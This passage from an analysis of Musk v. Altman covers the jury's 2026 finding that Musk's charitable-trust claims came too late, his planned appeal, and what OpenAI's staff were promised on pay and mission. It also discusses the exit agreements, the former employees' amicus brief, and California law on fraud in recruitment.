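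The words "has reason to" mean that the three years can start before a donor actually knows what happened. If the lab that Ellen supported secretly sold its research to a company in 2018, and she first learned of it in 2024, her three years would start in 2024. If the lab had instead sent her its plans for the company in 2018, and she had not read them, a court would probably treat her as knowing what she could have learned by reading them and asking a few questions.

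Because Musk sued on 5 August 2024, the cutoff dates were 5 August 2021 for the trust claim and 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment. The extra year for the trust claim made little difference, because Musk said he made his discovery in late 2022 or 2023, while OpenAI said he made it in 2020 or earlier.

Musk filed a state lawsuit in February 2024 but withdrew it before a hearing, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Judge's ruling gives Musk green light to press forward*. If he had continued with it, the cutoff for a trust claim would have been February 2021. The claim would still have been too late, because he had complained about Microsoft's capture of OpenAI five months before that date.

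The claim against Microsoft had a separate cutoff date because Musk did not sue the company until 14 November 2024, when he filed an amended complaint. The limitations period for aiding and abetting a breach of trust was also three years, so the cutoff was 14 November 2021. Piedmont Exedra gives that date when it explains the judge's instructions but later gives 14 November 2022, which must be an error because it would allow only two years.

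OpenAI twice asked Gonzalez Rogers to end the case before trial, arguing that Musk had sued too late. She refused both times because the answer depended on disputed facts. So at trial OpenAI had to show that Musk could have complained years earlier, while maintaining that he had nothing to complain about. This was awkward but consistent, since a claim can be both groundless and late. Musk's argument was even more awkward, because he had to persuade the jury that OpenAI's breach was flagrant, but that a co-founder to whom Altman had sent the plans could not reasonably have noticed it before August 2021.

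### The verdict

The nine-member jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers was free to reject its verdict. It heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses and began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 18 May 2026. At 10:23, while she was hearing evidence about possible remedies, a court official handed her a note saying the jury had finished.

The jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form, finding unanimously that Musk had brought his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed both claims, saying that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Press accounts differ on whether the jury ruled on that claim. Law360 reported that it did not need to, while the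 Daily Journal reported that it found that claim late as well.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that the jury answered only the questions about time limits on the verdict form. It did not decide whether Musk had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken its terms, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly. It also did not reach OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", the rule that a court may refuse to help a claimant who has behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI based that defence on Musk's efforts to hire away its staff for a rival. Law360's opening line, that the jury "cleared" OpenAI of breaching the trust, is therefore misleading.

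Under the instructions, the jury only had to find that Musk should have known, so the verdict does not establish that he did. Nor did the jurors have to say from which event he should have known. Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen had ended his closing argument by telling them to "just remember the tweet" of September 2020. Together with the March 2019 announcement, which Altman had sent to Musk in draft, the tweet would have been ample evidence that he should have known.

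### Whether the time limit was a technicality

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". He said nobody following the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and "the only question is WHEN they did it!" The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also attacked the judge and complained that her ruling would let people loot charities as long as they kept quiet about it for a few years. Savitt said the verdict was "not a technical decision" but "a substantive one".

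Musk is right that no court has decided whether OpenAI wronged him, and Savitt claims too much. But Musk's warning about quiet looting gets the rule wrong. A charity that hides what it has done gains nothing by waiting, because a donor's time to sue does not start until she has reason to find out. Musk lost because the jury thought he had reason to find out too long before he sued.

Musk could have made a better objection, which is that OpenAI changed by degrees, and a donor who watches a charity change slowly may not know when to act. If he had sued in March 2019, a judge might well have told him that a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control broke no promise. By the time the change was unmistakable, the deadline for suing over the earlier steps had passed. The discovery rule does not fully solve this problem. Still, a donor who is unsure whether to sue can write a letter of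 objection, and Musk apparently did not, even though he had received Altman's draft announcement by email.

Time limits exist partly because evidence decays. The jury had hundreds of documents, but witnesses in 2026 were trying to remember conversations from 2015 and 2017. Time limits also protect people outside the dispute who plan on existing arrangements lasting. Employees joined OpenAI after 2019 for salaries and equity in the for-profit company. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023 and built supercomputers for OpenAI, which assured Microsoft in each of their main agreements that the deal would breach no obligation to anyone else. Musk was asking the court to dismantle the company that all of them had relied on. That would have upset a handful of investors in March 2019, but by the time of the verdict OpenAI was worth about $852 billion.

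Not everyone's reliance deserves the same protection. An engineer who joined in 2021 had no reason to think that a former co-chair might try to undo the company. Microsoft saw a possible grievance and invested anyway, so it took that risk knowingly. Its technology chief had wondered in 2018 whether the donors knew about Altman's commercial plans. Notes from an October 2020 meeting of its executives mention not wanting "to get caught up in something", and record its chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that the company needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai".

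Microsoft's lawyers stress that Musk had Nadella's personal phone number and never called to object. Nadella testified that Musk did not call him about any of three milestones in the partnership, according to Litigation Daily. Because silence is not a promise, Musk would have wronged Microsoft under MacCormick's principle only if he had knowingly led it to count on his acceptance, and his public complaints suggest he did not. His silence towards Altman is harder to excuse, because Altman wrote to him about the company twice before OpenAI announced it, and Musk kept paying the rent afterwards.

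Employees and investors have relied on OpenAI's structure, which is a good reason not to undo it years later. Their reliance is a weaker reason for refusing to decide whether Altman and Brockman misled a donor, since such a finding need not take anything away from an engineer who joined in 2021. Limitation law does not draw this distinction, so a late claim fails whatever remedy the claimant seeks. Musk may therefore still have a moral complaint, but no court has ruled on it.

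The verdict does not settle when other donors should have known. The time limit might have started later for someone who gave a small sum in 2016 and received no term sheet from Altman. But even the 2023 deal, the latest starting point Musk could offer, is now more than three years old. A donor complaining about the October 2025 restructuring would have until about October 2028 to bring a trust claim, if she could show that her gift created a trust and that the restructuring was a new breach rather than the last stage of an old one.

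### The appeal

Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. But a party in federal court normally cannot appeal until the trial judge has resolved the whole case, and parts of his were unfinished. He and xAI still had antitrust and related claims against OpenAI, which had counterclaims against them.

There are two main ways around this. A trial judge can certify a particular ruling for immediate review, which the US District Court for the District of Arizona has described as limited to exceptional circumstances. Or she can enter final judgment on some claims while others continue, if there is "no just reason for delay". The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in *Wehner v. Genentech, Inc* (2022) that the Ninth Circuit has warned judges against doing this in ordinary cases. By 22 May Musk had asked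 Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal early, and OpenAI had opposed the request.

Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk won an order in July that could lead to the court considering his antitrust claims. They noted that the judge was sceptical of those claims. She had said after the trial that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry", Swift (2026) reported. The antitrust claims do not depend on what OpenAI promised its donors.

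As of early December 2026, there appears to be no reported ruling on the request for an early appeal, and the dismissal stands. If the Ninth Circuit hears the case, Musk will have to overcome a finding about what he knew and when. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, Gonzalez Rogers suggested that this would be difficult because timing is a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom disturb such findings. If he succeeded, he would still have to prove that a trust existed and that OpenAI had broken it. OpenAI could also defend the dismissal on other grounds, including its argument that a donor in Musk's position had no right to sue.

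## What staff were told when hired and how some objected to restructuring

Musk could draw on years of personal messages from Altman and Brockman, but most of the people OpenAI hired had only a job offer, a conversation or two about the mission, and whatever OpenAI had published by then. Unlike donors, who get nothing back for their money, employees are paid for their work, so the cost of relying on the mission depends on what they could have earned elsewhere.

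### What the first recruits gave up

OpenAI's founders knew they were asking staff to make a sacrifice. Three days before the launch, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the founding announcement that included the line "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". In the published version, they replaced it with "the work is difficult". Pay was about to rise by then. On launch day, Altman wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was preparing "massive counteroffers" for everyone at OpenAI, according to Business Insider. He asked whether he could raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

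OpenAI had offered the founding team $175,000 each, and the day after the launch it added $100,000. According to a February 2016 email from Brockman, released in the lawsuit, OpenAI told the researchers at the time of the raise that it was financially committed to them, and asked each for "a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers and trust we'll take care of them". Both sides made promises, but OpenAI's was about money, and Brockman's account does not mention the nonprofit.

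In the same email, Brockman listed what other companies were paying. OpenAI's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, give the pay of its leaders and best-paid staff, so readers can compare the two for a few people.

| Researcher | What a rival paid or offered per year | What OpenAI paid or offered |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 from DeepMind | $275,000 in 2016 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 at Google, mostly in stock | $808,000 in 2016, for about ten months |
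| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million from Facebook, offered verbally | $509,000 in 2017 |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in stock | About $300,000, including a target bonus |

Schulman earned slightly more than DeepMind had offered, though he thought he could have negotiated up to $300,000. Goodfellow took no obvious pay cut in his first year. The 2016 filing data on Siviq show that OpenAI paid him a $600,000 bonus, equal to the value of the stock he had received each year at Google. Google might have paid more to keep him, and he went back there after 11 months. Zaremba seems to have made a real financial sacrifice, although Facebook never put its figure in writing. Tulloch was close to accepting OpenAI's offer in February 2016 but worried about the pay cut.

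Sutskever is the hardest case to classify. OpenAI paid him $1.9 million in 2016, including a $1 million bonus. Yet he told Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, that he had turned down offers of "multiple times the dollar amount" he accepted, and that others had done the same. His pay then fell to about $749,000 in 2017 and $175,000 in 2018, less than half of what five other OpenAI researchers earned that year. Even very high pay can be a sacrifice if the alternative was higher, and refusing the alternative is good evidence that something besides money attracted him. That may not have been the nonprofit structure, since he also got to run the research of a new lab with colleagues he had helped to choose.

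The filings name only the best-paid people. OpenAI had 52 employees in 2016, and 16 of them received more than $100,000, though many had worked for only part of the year. Brockman's standard offer to new researchers that February was a salary of $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000, which could fall to zero. Metz reported that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 in salary and stock at the large technology companies. A researcher on OpenAI's standard terms therefore earned about the bottom of that range with the full target bonus, and well below it without one. These less famous recruits probably have a better claim to have accepted low pay than anyone in the table except Zaremba.

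OpenAI did not insist that recruits take a pay cut. Brockman asked whether it should hire Tulloch only if he was excited enough to accept one, and Musk answered that whatever it took to get the best people was "fine by me". In his first email to Musk about the idea, in May 2015, Altman had already suggested a nonprofit whose staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". At first this meant stock in other companies, with new recruits able to take their bonus as shares in Y Combinator or possibly SpaceX. Brockman calculated that $125,000 taken in Y Combinator stock might be worth $750,000 eight years later. Musk had objected in November 2015 that such stock "muddies the alignment of incentives", and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. OpenAI has since published Musk's emails to support its argument that he wanted a for-profit himself.

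### What recruits heard about the mission

Reliance claims depend on whether the speaker meant the hearer to act on what they said. The evidence of that intent is unusually direct for the founding announcement. While they were drafting it, Musk wrote to Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Two weeks earlier, Brockman had told Musk that the message had to appeal to the research community, or at least to the part of it they wanted to hire.

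The founders' private view of openness was more qualified than their pitch. In January 2016 someone sent Musk an article arguing that openly sharing powerful AI could be dangerous, and Musk forwarded it. Sutskever replied that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the lab got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for now, partly "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup."

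This email is awkward for OpenAI because a researcher who joined in 2016 because the lab published its work was drawn by a policy that its research director expected to end and valued partly as a way to recruit. This falls short of fraud, since OpenAI did publish its research in those years and had never promised to publish forever. The founders were also open about some of their doubts. In March 2016 Brockman prepared an answer for a fact-checker at the magazine Wired, saying that giving research away "might not be the best approach" in the longer term. But a recruit who had asked in 2016 how long the openness would last deserved to hear what Sutskever had told Musk.

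In November 2015, Altman also proposed that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts refer to this rule. The released emails don't show whether OpenAI adopted the proposal. Employees otherwise have few commitments they can enforce, and such a contract clause might have given them one.

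### How equity changed the calculation

From March 2019, employees could receive a stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm. The pay that some had earlier given up soon looked small compared with these stakes. A researcher who had forgone $750,000 a year for the three years before the for-profit arm existed would have lost about $2.25 million. At the trial in May 2026, OpenAI employee Joshua Achiam accepted that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

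Staff did not have to wait for OpenAI to list its shares before selling some of them. A report on a Chinese financial site, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), describes three rounds of sales:

| Sale | Amount | OpenAI's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.5 billion | Not given |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion |

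Investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank had bought the shares in the earlier rounds, but in August 2026 OpenAI itself bought shares from current and former staff.

Gains on this scale settle most complaints about lost pay, but not those of people who left before OpenAI had any equity to give. Goodfellow returned to Google, Andrej Karpathy moved to Tesla (he later returned to OpenAI for a time), and Pieter Abbeel and two other researchers left to start a robotics company. Goodfellow and Abbeel had earned well, but a less prominent colleague who left in 2018 could fairly say that he had worked for a charity at low pay and that his work later helped make other people rich.

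Money cannot resolve every employee's complaint. Someone who joined because he thought a nonprofit board would restrain the company if it became reckless has lost that safeguard. A researcher who chose OpenAI over another lab for that reason also lost the chance to spend those years somewhere he would have trusted more.

### The exit agreements

Equity also gave OpenAI a way to keep former employees quiet. In May 2024, press reports revealed that the company had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize it. Signers could break the agreement just by mentioning it, and those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the part of their stake they had already earned.

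Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested equity and was embarrassed by it. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that documents bearing his signature then surfaced. Chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely, so the signature does not prove that he lied, but it makes his denial harder to believe. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

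Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had refused to sign before any of this became public. He believed he was giving up equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI's reversal let him keep it, but he did not know that would happen when he refused.

The agreements limit what anyone can infer from the silence of OpenAI's former staff. Under the test for reliance claims, a person who releases the speaker from a commitment has no complaint. Someone who stays silent for years because speaking might cost him most of his savings has not given that release, though his silence might look like acceptance. The lack of an earlier protest is therefore weak evidence that someone who signed and left before May 2024 was content.

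### The twelve former employees

On 11 April 2025, less than a year after OpenAI released its former staff, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked Gonzalez Rogers to accept an *amicus* brief on behalf of twelve of them. An *amicus* brief is a filing in which outsiders offer a court information or arguments about someone else's case. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists the twelve as Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. Most had worked on AI safety or policy.

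They had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, so their evidence concerns a different promise from the one made to the first recruits. By 2018 the Charter was replacing the founding announcement as OpenAI's main statement of its mission, and after March 2019 the important assurance was that the nonprofit would control the company. Few of them can have taken a risk like Zaremba's. The nonprofit and its related companies paid Hilton about $241,000 in 2020 and Campbell about $202,000 in 2022. These figures include benefits but may not include equity.

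According to The Decoder, the brief described nonprofit control as a critical condition of their involvement and an important recruiting tool, especially for people worried about AI safety. Some recruits reportedly turned down Google or Anthropic because they trusted the nonprofit to oversee the company. As evidence of what leaders had said, the brief cited internal documents and Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. Altman said that the nonprofit kept control, that OpenAI limited returns to its investors and staff, and that the nonprofit's main beneficiary was humanity, "not OpenAI investors".

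These assurances were much firmer than anything in the 2015 announcement. They described how OpenAI was organized at the time but did not promise to keep that structure, and OpenAI had said in 2019 that it might update its arrangements. But an employer that tells a worried candidate that the nonprofit is in charge, and knows that this is why he is choosing it over Anthropic, has invited him to rely on the nonprofit staying in charge. On MacCormick's view, that could be enough for a moral claim. The strength of the claim depends on what each candidate heard in private, and press accounts of the brief give few details of those conversations.

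The brief also made a practical argument about the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI. It said that if OpenAI gave up nonprofit control, as it was then proposing, the company could "no longer credibly commit" to stepping aside, because shareholders would want it to race ahead, perhaps by cutting corners on safety. This treats structure as part of the promise about purpose, since a lab is less likely to keep a promise if the people who control it would lose money as a result. According to NBC San Diego, Lessig wrote that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders". This groups employees with donors, although a donor could have attached conditions to her gift and most employees had little chance to set any.

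Markov, a former researcher who had moved to Anthropic, added a three-page declaration. He wrote that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about the exit agreements. He concluded that Altman had probably lied about other things, including his commitment to the Charter, which Markov called "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent".

The first part of this is evidence, because Markov was an employee and heard what Altman told the staff. The second part is weaker because it is an inference. Someone who lies about an embarrassing contract in 2024 may still have meant what he said about a charter in 2018, and Markov does not appear to have had a private record of Altman's intentions like Brockman's notes.

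His motives are easier to assess. He worked for a competitor, which would give him a reason to damage OpenAI, but he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood "to lose a lot of money" if Musk won. People seldom testify against their own financial interests unless they believe what they say. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) described the twelve as backing Musk, but Markov wrote on X that the filing had nothing to do with Musk and that the nonprofit needed to keep control.

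OpenAI replied that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It added that it was adopting the same structure as Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked. The twelve had objected that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would close, and OpenAI's reply did not address the loss of control. Under the plan OpenAI had published in December 2024, the nonprofit would have lost it.

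### Why the judge refused the brief

Gonzalez Rogers never weighed whether the former employees' account was true. In a footnote to her May 2025 order on the motions to dismiss, she declined to accept their brief because it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues she had to decide. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so new evidence about what happened does not help at that stage. She had earlier accepted a brief from Encode, an advocacy group, but it concerned Musk's request for an injunction, where the effect of the restructuring was directly in question.

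Some of their evidence reached the court in May 2026, when Campbell, one of the twelve, testified for Musk. According to Piedmont Exedra, she told the jury that the mission of benefiting humanity had attracted her to OpenAI, and that the company turned from research towards commercial products while she was there. At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and she left because she saw no other job there that would let her continue the work. She said it would be "difficult to achieve the mission" without that work. On cross-examination she accepted that commercial AI products required huge amounts of computing power, but thought the mission did not necessarily need it.

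Her complaint was mainly about how OpenAI used its staff and money. An organization can neglect safety research or fund a lot of it whether or not it is a nonprofit. Jan Leike, who led much of OpenAI's safety work before resigning in 2024, linked safety research to nonprofit status more explicitly when he objected to the restructuring. He wrote that it was "not what I signed up for" and that the nonprofit needed to uphold the mission.

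### The letter to the attorneys general

Less than two weeks after Lessig filed the brief, a larger group of former OpenAI employees and outside experts addressed an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They published it on the Not For Private Gain website and sent it to the nonprofit's directors. According to Fortune, the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, and Lessig himself.

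Hinton and Russell had never worked at OpenAI and had no promise from it to enforce, but they did not need one. An attorney general acts for the public, so the letter's signatories could ask whether OpenAI was keeping to its charitable purpose without showing that it had misled anyone in particular. Unlike in the brief, the former employees did not have to prove what a recruiter once told them, but they had to give up any personal complaint. By early May OpenAI had dropped its plan to end nonprofit control.

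### Staff who wanted Altman back

Twelve former employees, most of them from safety and policy teams, are a small and unusual sample of OpenAI's staff. The staff's largest public statement, by contrast, opposed the nonprofit's board. On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Sutskever, who had voted to fire him, signed it too. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

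For years OpenAI had described a board that could overrule commercial interests, but when the board used that power, nearly all the staff sided against it. This is the best evidence that nonprofit control mattered less to most staff than the twelve suggested. In their letter, staff complained that directors had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". A strict reader of the Charter might have agreed with the directors, since OpenAI had said that its primary duty was to humanity.

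The letter is weaker evidence about the later restructuring. Its signers asked for different directors, not for OpenAI to abolish the nonprofit board or remove its control. OpenAI did not publish its plan to remove that control until 13 months later. The directors had explained very little. Director Tasha McCauley testified in a recorded deposition that the board could not trust what Altman told it. She also said she had heard reports that he and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Staff who heard only one side may have been defending their colleagues, their jobs or both.

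Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion and a collapse would have ended the sale. Musk's lawyers made a similar point at the trial when they questioned Achiam, a witness for OpenAI, about his equity. Such interests are a reason for caution, but they don't make the employees wrong, and someone who owns shares can sincerely believe that OpenAI needs investors to pursue its mission. OpenAI also played parts of McCauley's deposition to show that even a director who had voted to remove Altman believed the lab needed huge outside investment.

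An employee who signed the letter, sold shares and raised no objection to the 2025 restructuring would have trouble complaining about it now. But each person's claim depends on what OpenAI told them and what they did in response, so the twelve could each have a good claim even if 700 others had none.

### DeepMind and Anthropic

Staff at Google DeepMind relied on Google's commitment to limit how it used their work. When Google bought the London lab in 2014, the lab's founders reportedly required that Google not use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. In 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed an internal letter objecting that Google's contracts with military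 organizations contradicted those principles. In February 2025 Google removed the list of prohibited uses from the principles. That spring about 300 of DeepMind's London staff reportedly sought to join a union, partly because of the change.

A ban on weapons is far easier to test than a promise to benefit humanity, so DeepMind's staff can more easily show that Google changed its position. It is harder for them to show that Google broke a promise to them. If the 2014 condition was a promise, Google made it to DeepMind's founders, who could release Google from it. One founder, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote the post that announced the 2025 principles and argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. A researcher who joined because of the condition relied on terms that Google had agreed with other people. The 2018 principles give that researcher a better argument, because Google published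 them for everyone, including its own staff.

Anthropic's employees have less reason to complain about structure. Former OpenAI staff founded the company in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, so nobody joined it believing that a charity controlled it. OpenAI ignored this difference when it told critics that it was only copying Anthropic. Anthropic's staff have also done well financially. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) estimates that employees of the two companies had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026.

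Anthropic's staff could still complain if the company departed from its stated purpose of developing AI safely. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team there, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including inside the company. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a specific promise to him.

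## Whether employees can enforce the mission they were hired for

A researcher who joined a lab for its mission and believes the lab has since abandoned it could sue over what the lab told her when it hired her. She could also try, as Musk did, to make the charity keep to its purpose. California courts protect employees against lies in recruitment, but an employee has little chance of enforcing a charity's purpose.

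### Lies that persuade someone to take a job

In 1989 Andrew Lazar was president of his family's restaurant equipment company in New York and earned $120,000 a year. Rykoff-Sexton wanted him as a manager in Los Angeles and spent months recruiting him. He said he would move only for a secure job with significant raises. According to Lazar, Rykoff's executives told him that he would keep the job as long as he performed well, that the company was financially strong, and that his pay would start at $130,000 and soon reach $150,000. When he asked for a written contract, they refused and told him "our word is our bond". He moved his wife and two teenage children to California. Rykoff eliminated his job two years later, although he had done it well.

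Lazar alleged that the executives had known their statements were false. He said Rykoff had just had its worst results in recent history, limited annual raises to 2 or 3 percent, and was planning a merger that would eliminate his position. In *Lazar v. Superior Court (Rykoff-Sexton, Inc.)* (Werdegar, 1996), the California Supreme Court held that Lazar could sue for fraud if his allegations were true. The case had not yet gone to trial, so the court did not decide whether they were.

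To win, Lazar would have to prove the elements of promissory fraud, including that when Rykoff made its promises, it did not intend to keep them. The planned merger and the limit on raises were useful evidence because both already existed when Rykoff made promises that contradicted them. An employee who accuses a corporation of fraud must also say who made the false statements, what authority they had to speak for the company, whom they told, and when.

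Rykoff relied on *Hunter v. Up-Right* (1993), in which a supervisor falsely told a welder that the company had decided to eliminate his job, and the welder resigned. The welder had no fraud claim, because the company could have dismissed him anyway and the lie left him no worse off. Rykoff, however, had no power to make Lazar leave New York. Werdegar added that Rykoff presumably could not have hired Lazar by telling the truth, since he had insisted on assurances. This reasoning favours a recruit who asked OpenAI whether it would stay a nonprofit before she accepted its offer, because her question shows that the answer mattered to her.

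Lazar could seek the cost of uprooting his family and the income and security he had given up in New York, but he could seek the income he lost through his dismissal only under his contract claim. California courts have also let a worker recover income he lost by leaving a secure job because of false promises about pay, according to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide by the law firm Seyfarth. A researcher who turned down a better offer could make a similar argument, though an offer is harder to prove than a salary she was already earning.

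California Labor Code section 970 gives workers a narrower claim with a larger remedy. It prohibits anyone from persuading a worker to move to, from or within California for a job by knowingly making false statements about the kind of work, how long it will last, what it pays, housing or strikes. A worker who wins can recover double damages, and breaking the law is a misdemeanour, according to the state's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 2710. Solicitation of Employee by Misrepresentation*.

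The legislature wrote section 970 to protect migrant workers, but courts apply it to professionals too. In *Seubert v. McKesson Corp* (1990), a salesman had moved from Pennsylvania after his new employer told him that its computer system for pharmacies was already operating in California. The first system it installed there lacked the list of drugs that the state would pay for. His complaint was about the employer's product rather than his pay or job security, so the case may help a recruit whom a lab misled about its research. But section 970 only protects people who relocated for the job. A researcher who already lived in San Francisco when she chose OpenAI over Google could not use it, even if OpenAI had misled her.

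### What at-will employment rules out

Employment in California is normally at will, meaning either side can end it at any time, with or without a reason. ALFA International's *California* (2024) traces the rule to section 2922 of the Labor Code, which applies to any job without a specified term.

An at-will agreement makes it hard for an employee to rely on promises of a long career. In the California Court of Appeal's *White v. Smule, Inc.* (2022), a music app company recruited Kenneth White from Washington State to reorganize its project management, then dismissed him five months later. White argued that the company had planned all along to give the work to its office in Bulgaria. The court held that he could not reasonably have relied on talk of long-term employment because he had signed an at-will agreement. But he could have relied on what the company told him about the work itself,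 and the court let that part of his claim continue. Seyfarth quotes the court's remark that an at-will employer does not have "carte blanche to lie" to get someone to accept a job.

An at-will clause does not excuse lies about pay either. In *Lacagnina v. Comprehend Systems, Inc.* (2018), an employee said that a company's founders had misled him about his compensation, and a jury awarded him $226,446 for fraud. The trial judge removed that award because he thought the fraud had caused the employee no loss. The court of appeal reversed him in part, and held that a company that never meant to honour the terms could not use an at-will clause as a defence.

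An at-will agreement should therefore not defeat a claim about the mission. A lab's right to dismiss a researcher tomorrow gives her no reason to doubt its word that it is a charity. White's offer letter contained a clause more likely to defeat such a claim, which said that promises outside the letter did not bind the company. The clause did not stop White from alleging deliberate lies. But if a recruiter sincerely promised that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, a similar clause could make relying on his promise unreasonable, which would defeat a claim of promissory estoppel. Without such a clause, an estoppel claim may succeed in California. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) notes that an employer there can be liable on that basis for persuading someone to leave another job, even an at-will one, while many states would refuse the claim.

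### Why a mission is harder to sue on than a salary

Few judges would want to enforce a lab's promise to benefit all of humanity, because they would have to decide whether its products do so and then put a dollar value on any shortfall. A promise about pay is easier to enforce. If a lab promises a researcher $300,000 a year and pays her $200,000, a judge can find the breach by comparing her contract with her pay records, and her loss is $100,000 a year.

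Google dismissed three engineers after they organized against its work for US border authorities. They sued, arguing that "Don't be evil", a motto in Google's code of conduct, was part of their contracts. In WHYY's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed ‘Don’t Be Evil’ motto*, their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, said the phrase must mean something, since Google could dismiss employees for failing to live up to it. Her argument is a good reply to the objection that the motto is too vague, but a rule that employees must follow is not obviously a promise about how their employer will run its business. Google settled the case on undisclosed terms, KTVZ reported, so no court ruled on the argument.

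A promise about structure is much easier to test, because a lab either is or isn't a nonprofit. In *Musk v. Altman* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers quoted Lazar's case when she let Musk's fraud claim proceed over assurances that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. An employee given the same assurances could use her reasoning.

The employee would still have to prove what the speaker intended at the time, so the date she joined matters a great deal. The released emails contain little evidence that the founders were secretly planning in 2016 to turn OpenAI into a business. By November 2017, however, Brockman was writing privately that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit. If he told a recruit that winter that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and she turned down a better offer because of it, she would have had a stronger fraud claim than Musk. Her whole sacrifice would have come after Brockman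 wrote those notes, whereas Musk had made most of his gifts before then. No recruit is known to have made such a claim, and it would now almost certainly be too late. OpenAI moved all its employees into the new for-profit company in 2019, so they could hardly say they had not noticed the change, and the three-year limit for fraud claims would have run out in about 2022.

### Whether staff can enforce the charity's purpose

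Employees of a charity often earn less than they could elsewhere. A footnote in *Courts, Constituencies, and the Enforcement of Fiduciary Duties in the Nonprofit Sector* (Mead and Pollack, 2016) suggests that such an employee may be a "partial donor of labor". The paper also explains that a charity can attract these gifts because it cannot distribute its surplus to owners, so people trust it to spend their time and money on its mission. This describes OpenAI's first recruits well. A researcher who accepted $200,000 a year less than a competitor offered gave up more money than many donors contributed.

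The law treats a gift of labour differently from a gift of property. A trust can hold only property, so a researcher does not become a settlor by contributing her labour. A claim in unjust enrichment would be no easier, because it would concern her services, and she was paid the salary she agreed to for them.

The remaining possibility is that employees could sue because they have a special interest in the charity, a basis California has recognized since *Holt*. The most favourable precedent for staff is *Jones v. Grant* (Faulkner, 1977), in which an Alabama court allowed teachers, staff and students at Daniel Payne College to sue its president and directors for allegedly misusing money from the federal government and a church. The donors had given some of that money to improve the faculty and staff, who were therefore beneficiaries of the trust as well as employees. The court also thought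 that attorneys general supervised charities too little to be the only people who could sue.

Other courts have refused standing to members of a college or similar institution. Mead and Pollack cite decisions from Georgia, Pennsylvania and Connecticut, and describe standing based on a special interest as rare and poorly defined. In Colorado, according to the Colorado Bar Association's *Herbst v. University of Colorado Foundation*, a person needs a right to benefits that differ from those of the general public to have standing. Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Court Reaffirms UPMIFA’s Standing Requirements* reports that merely being a student, graduate or faculty member was not enough.

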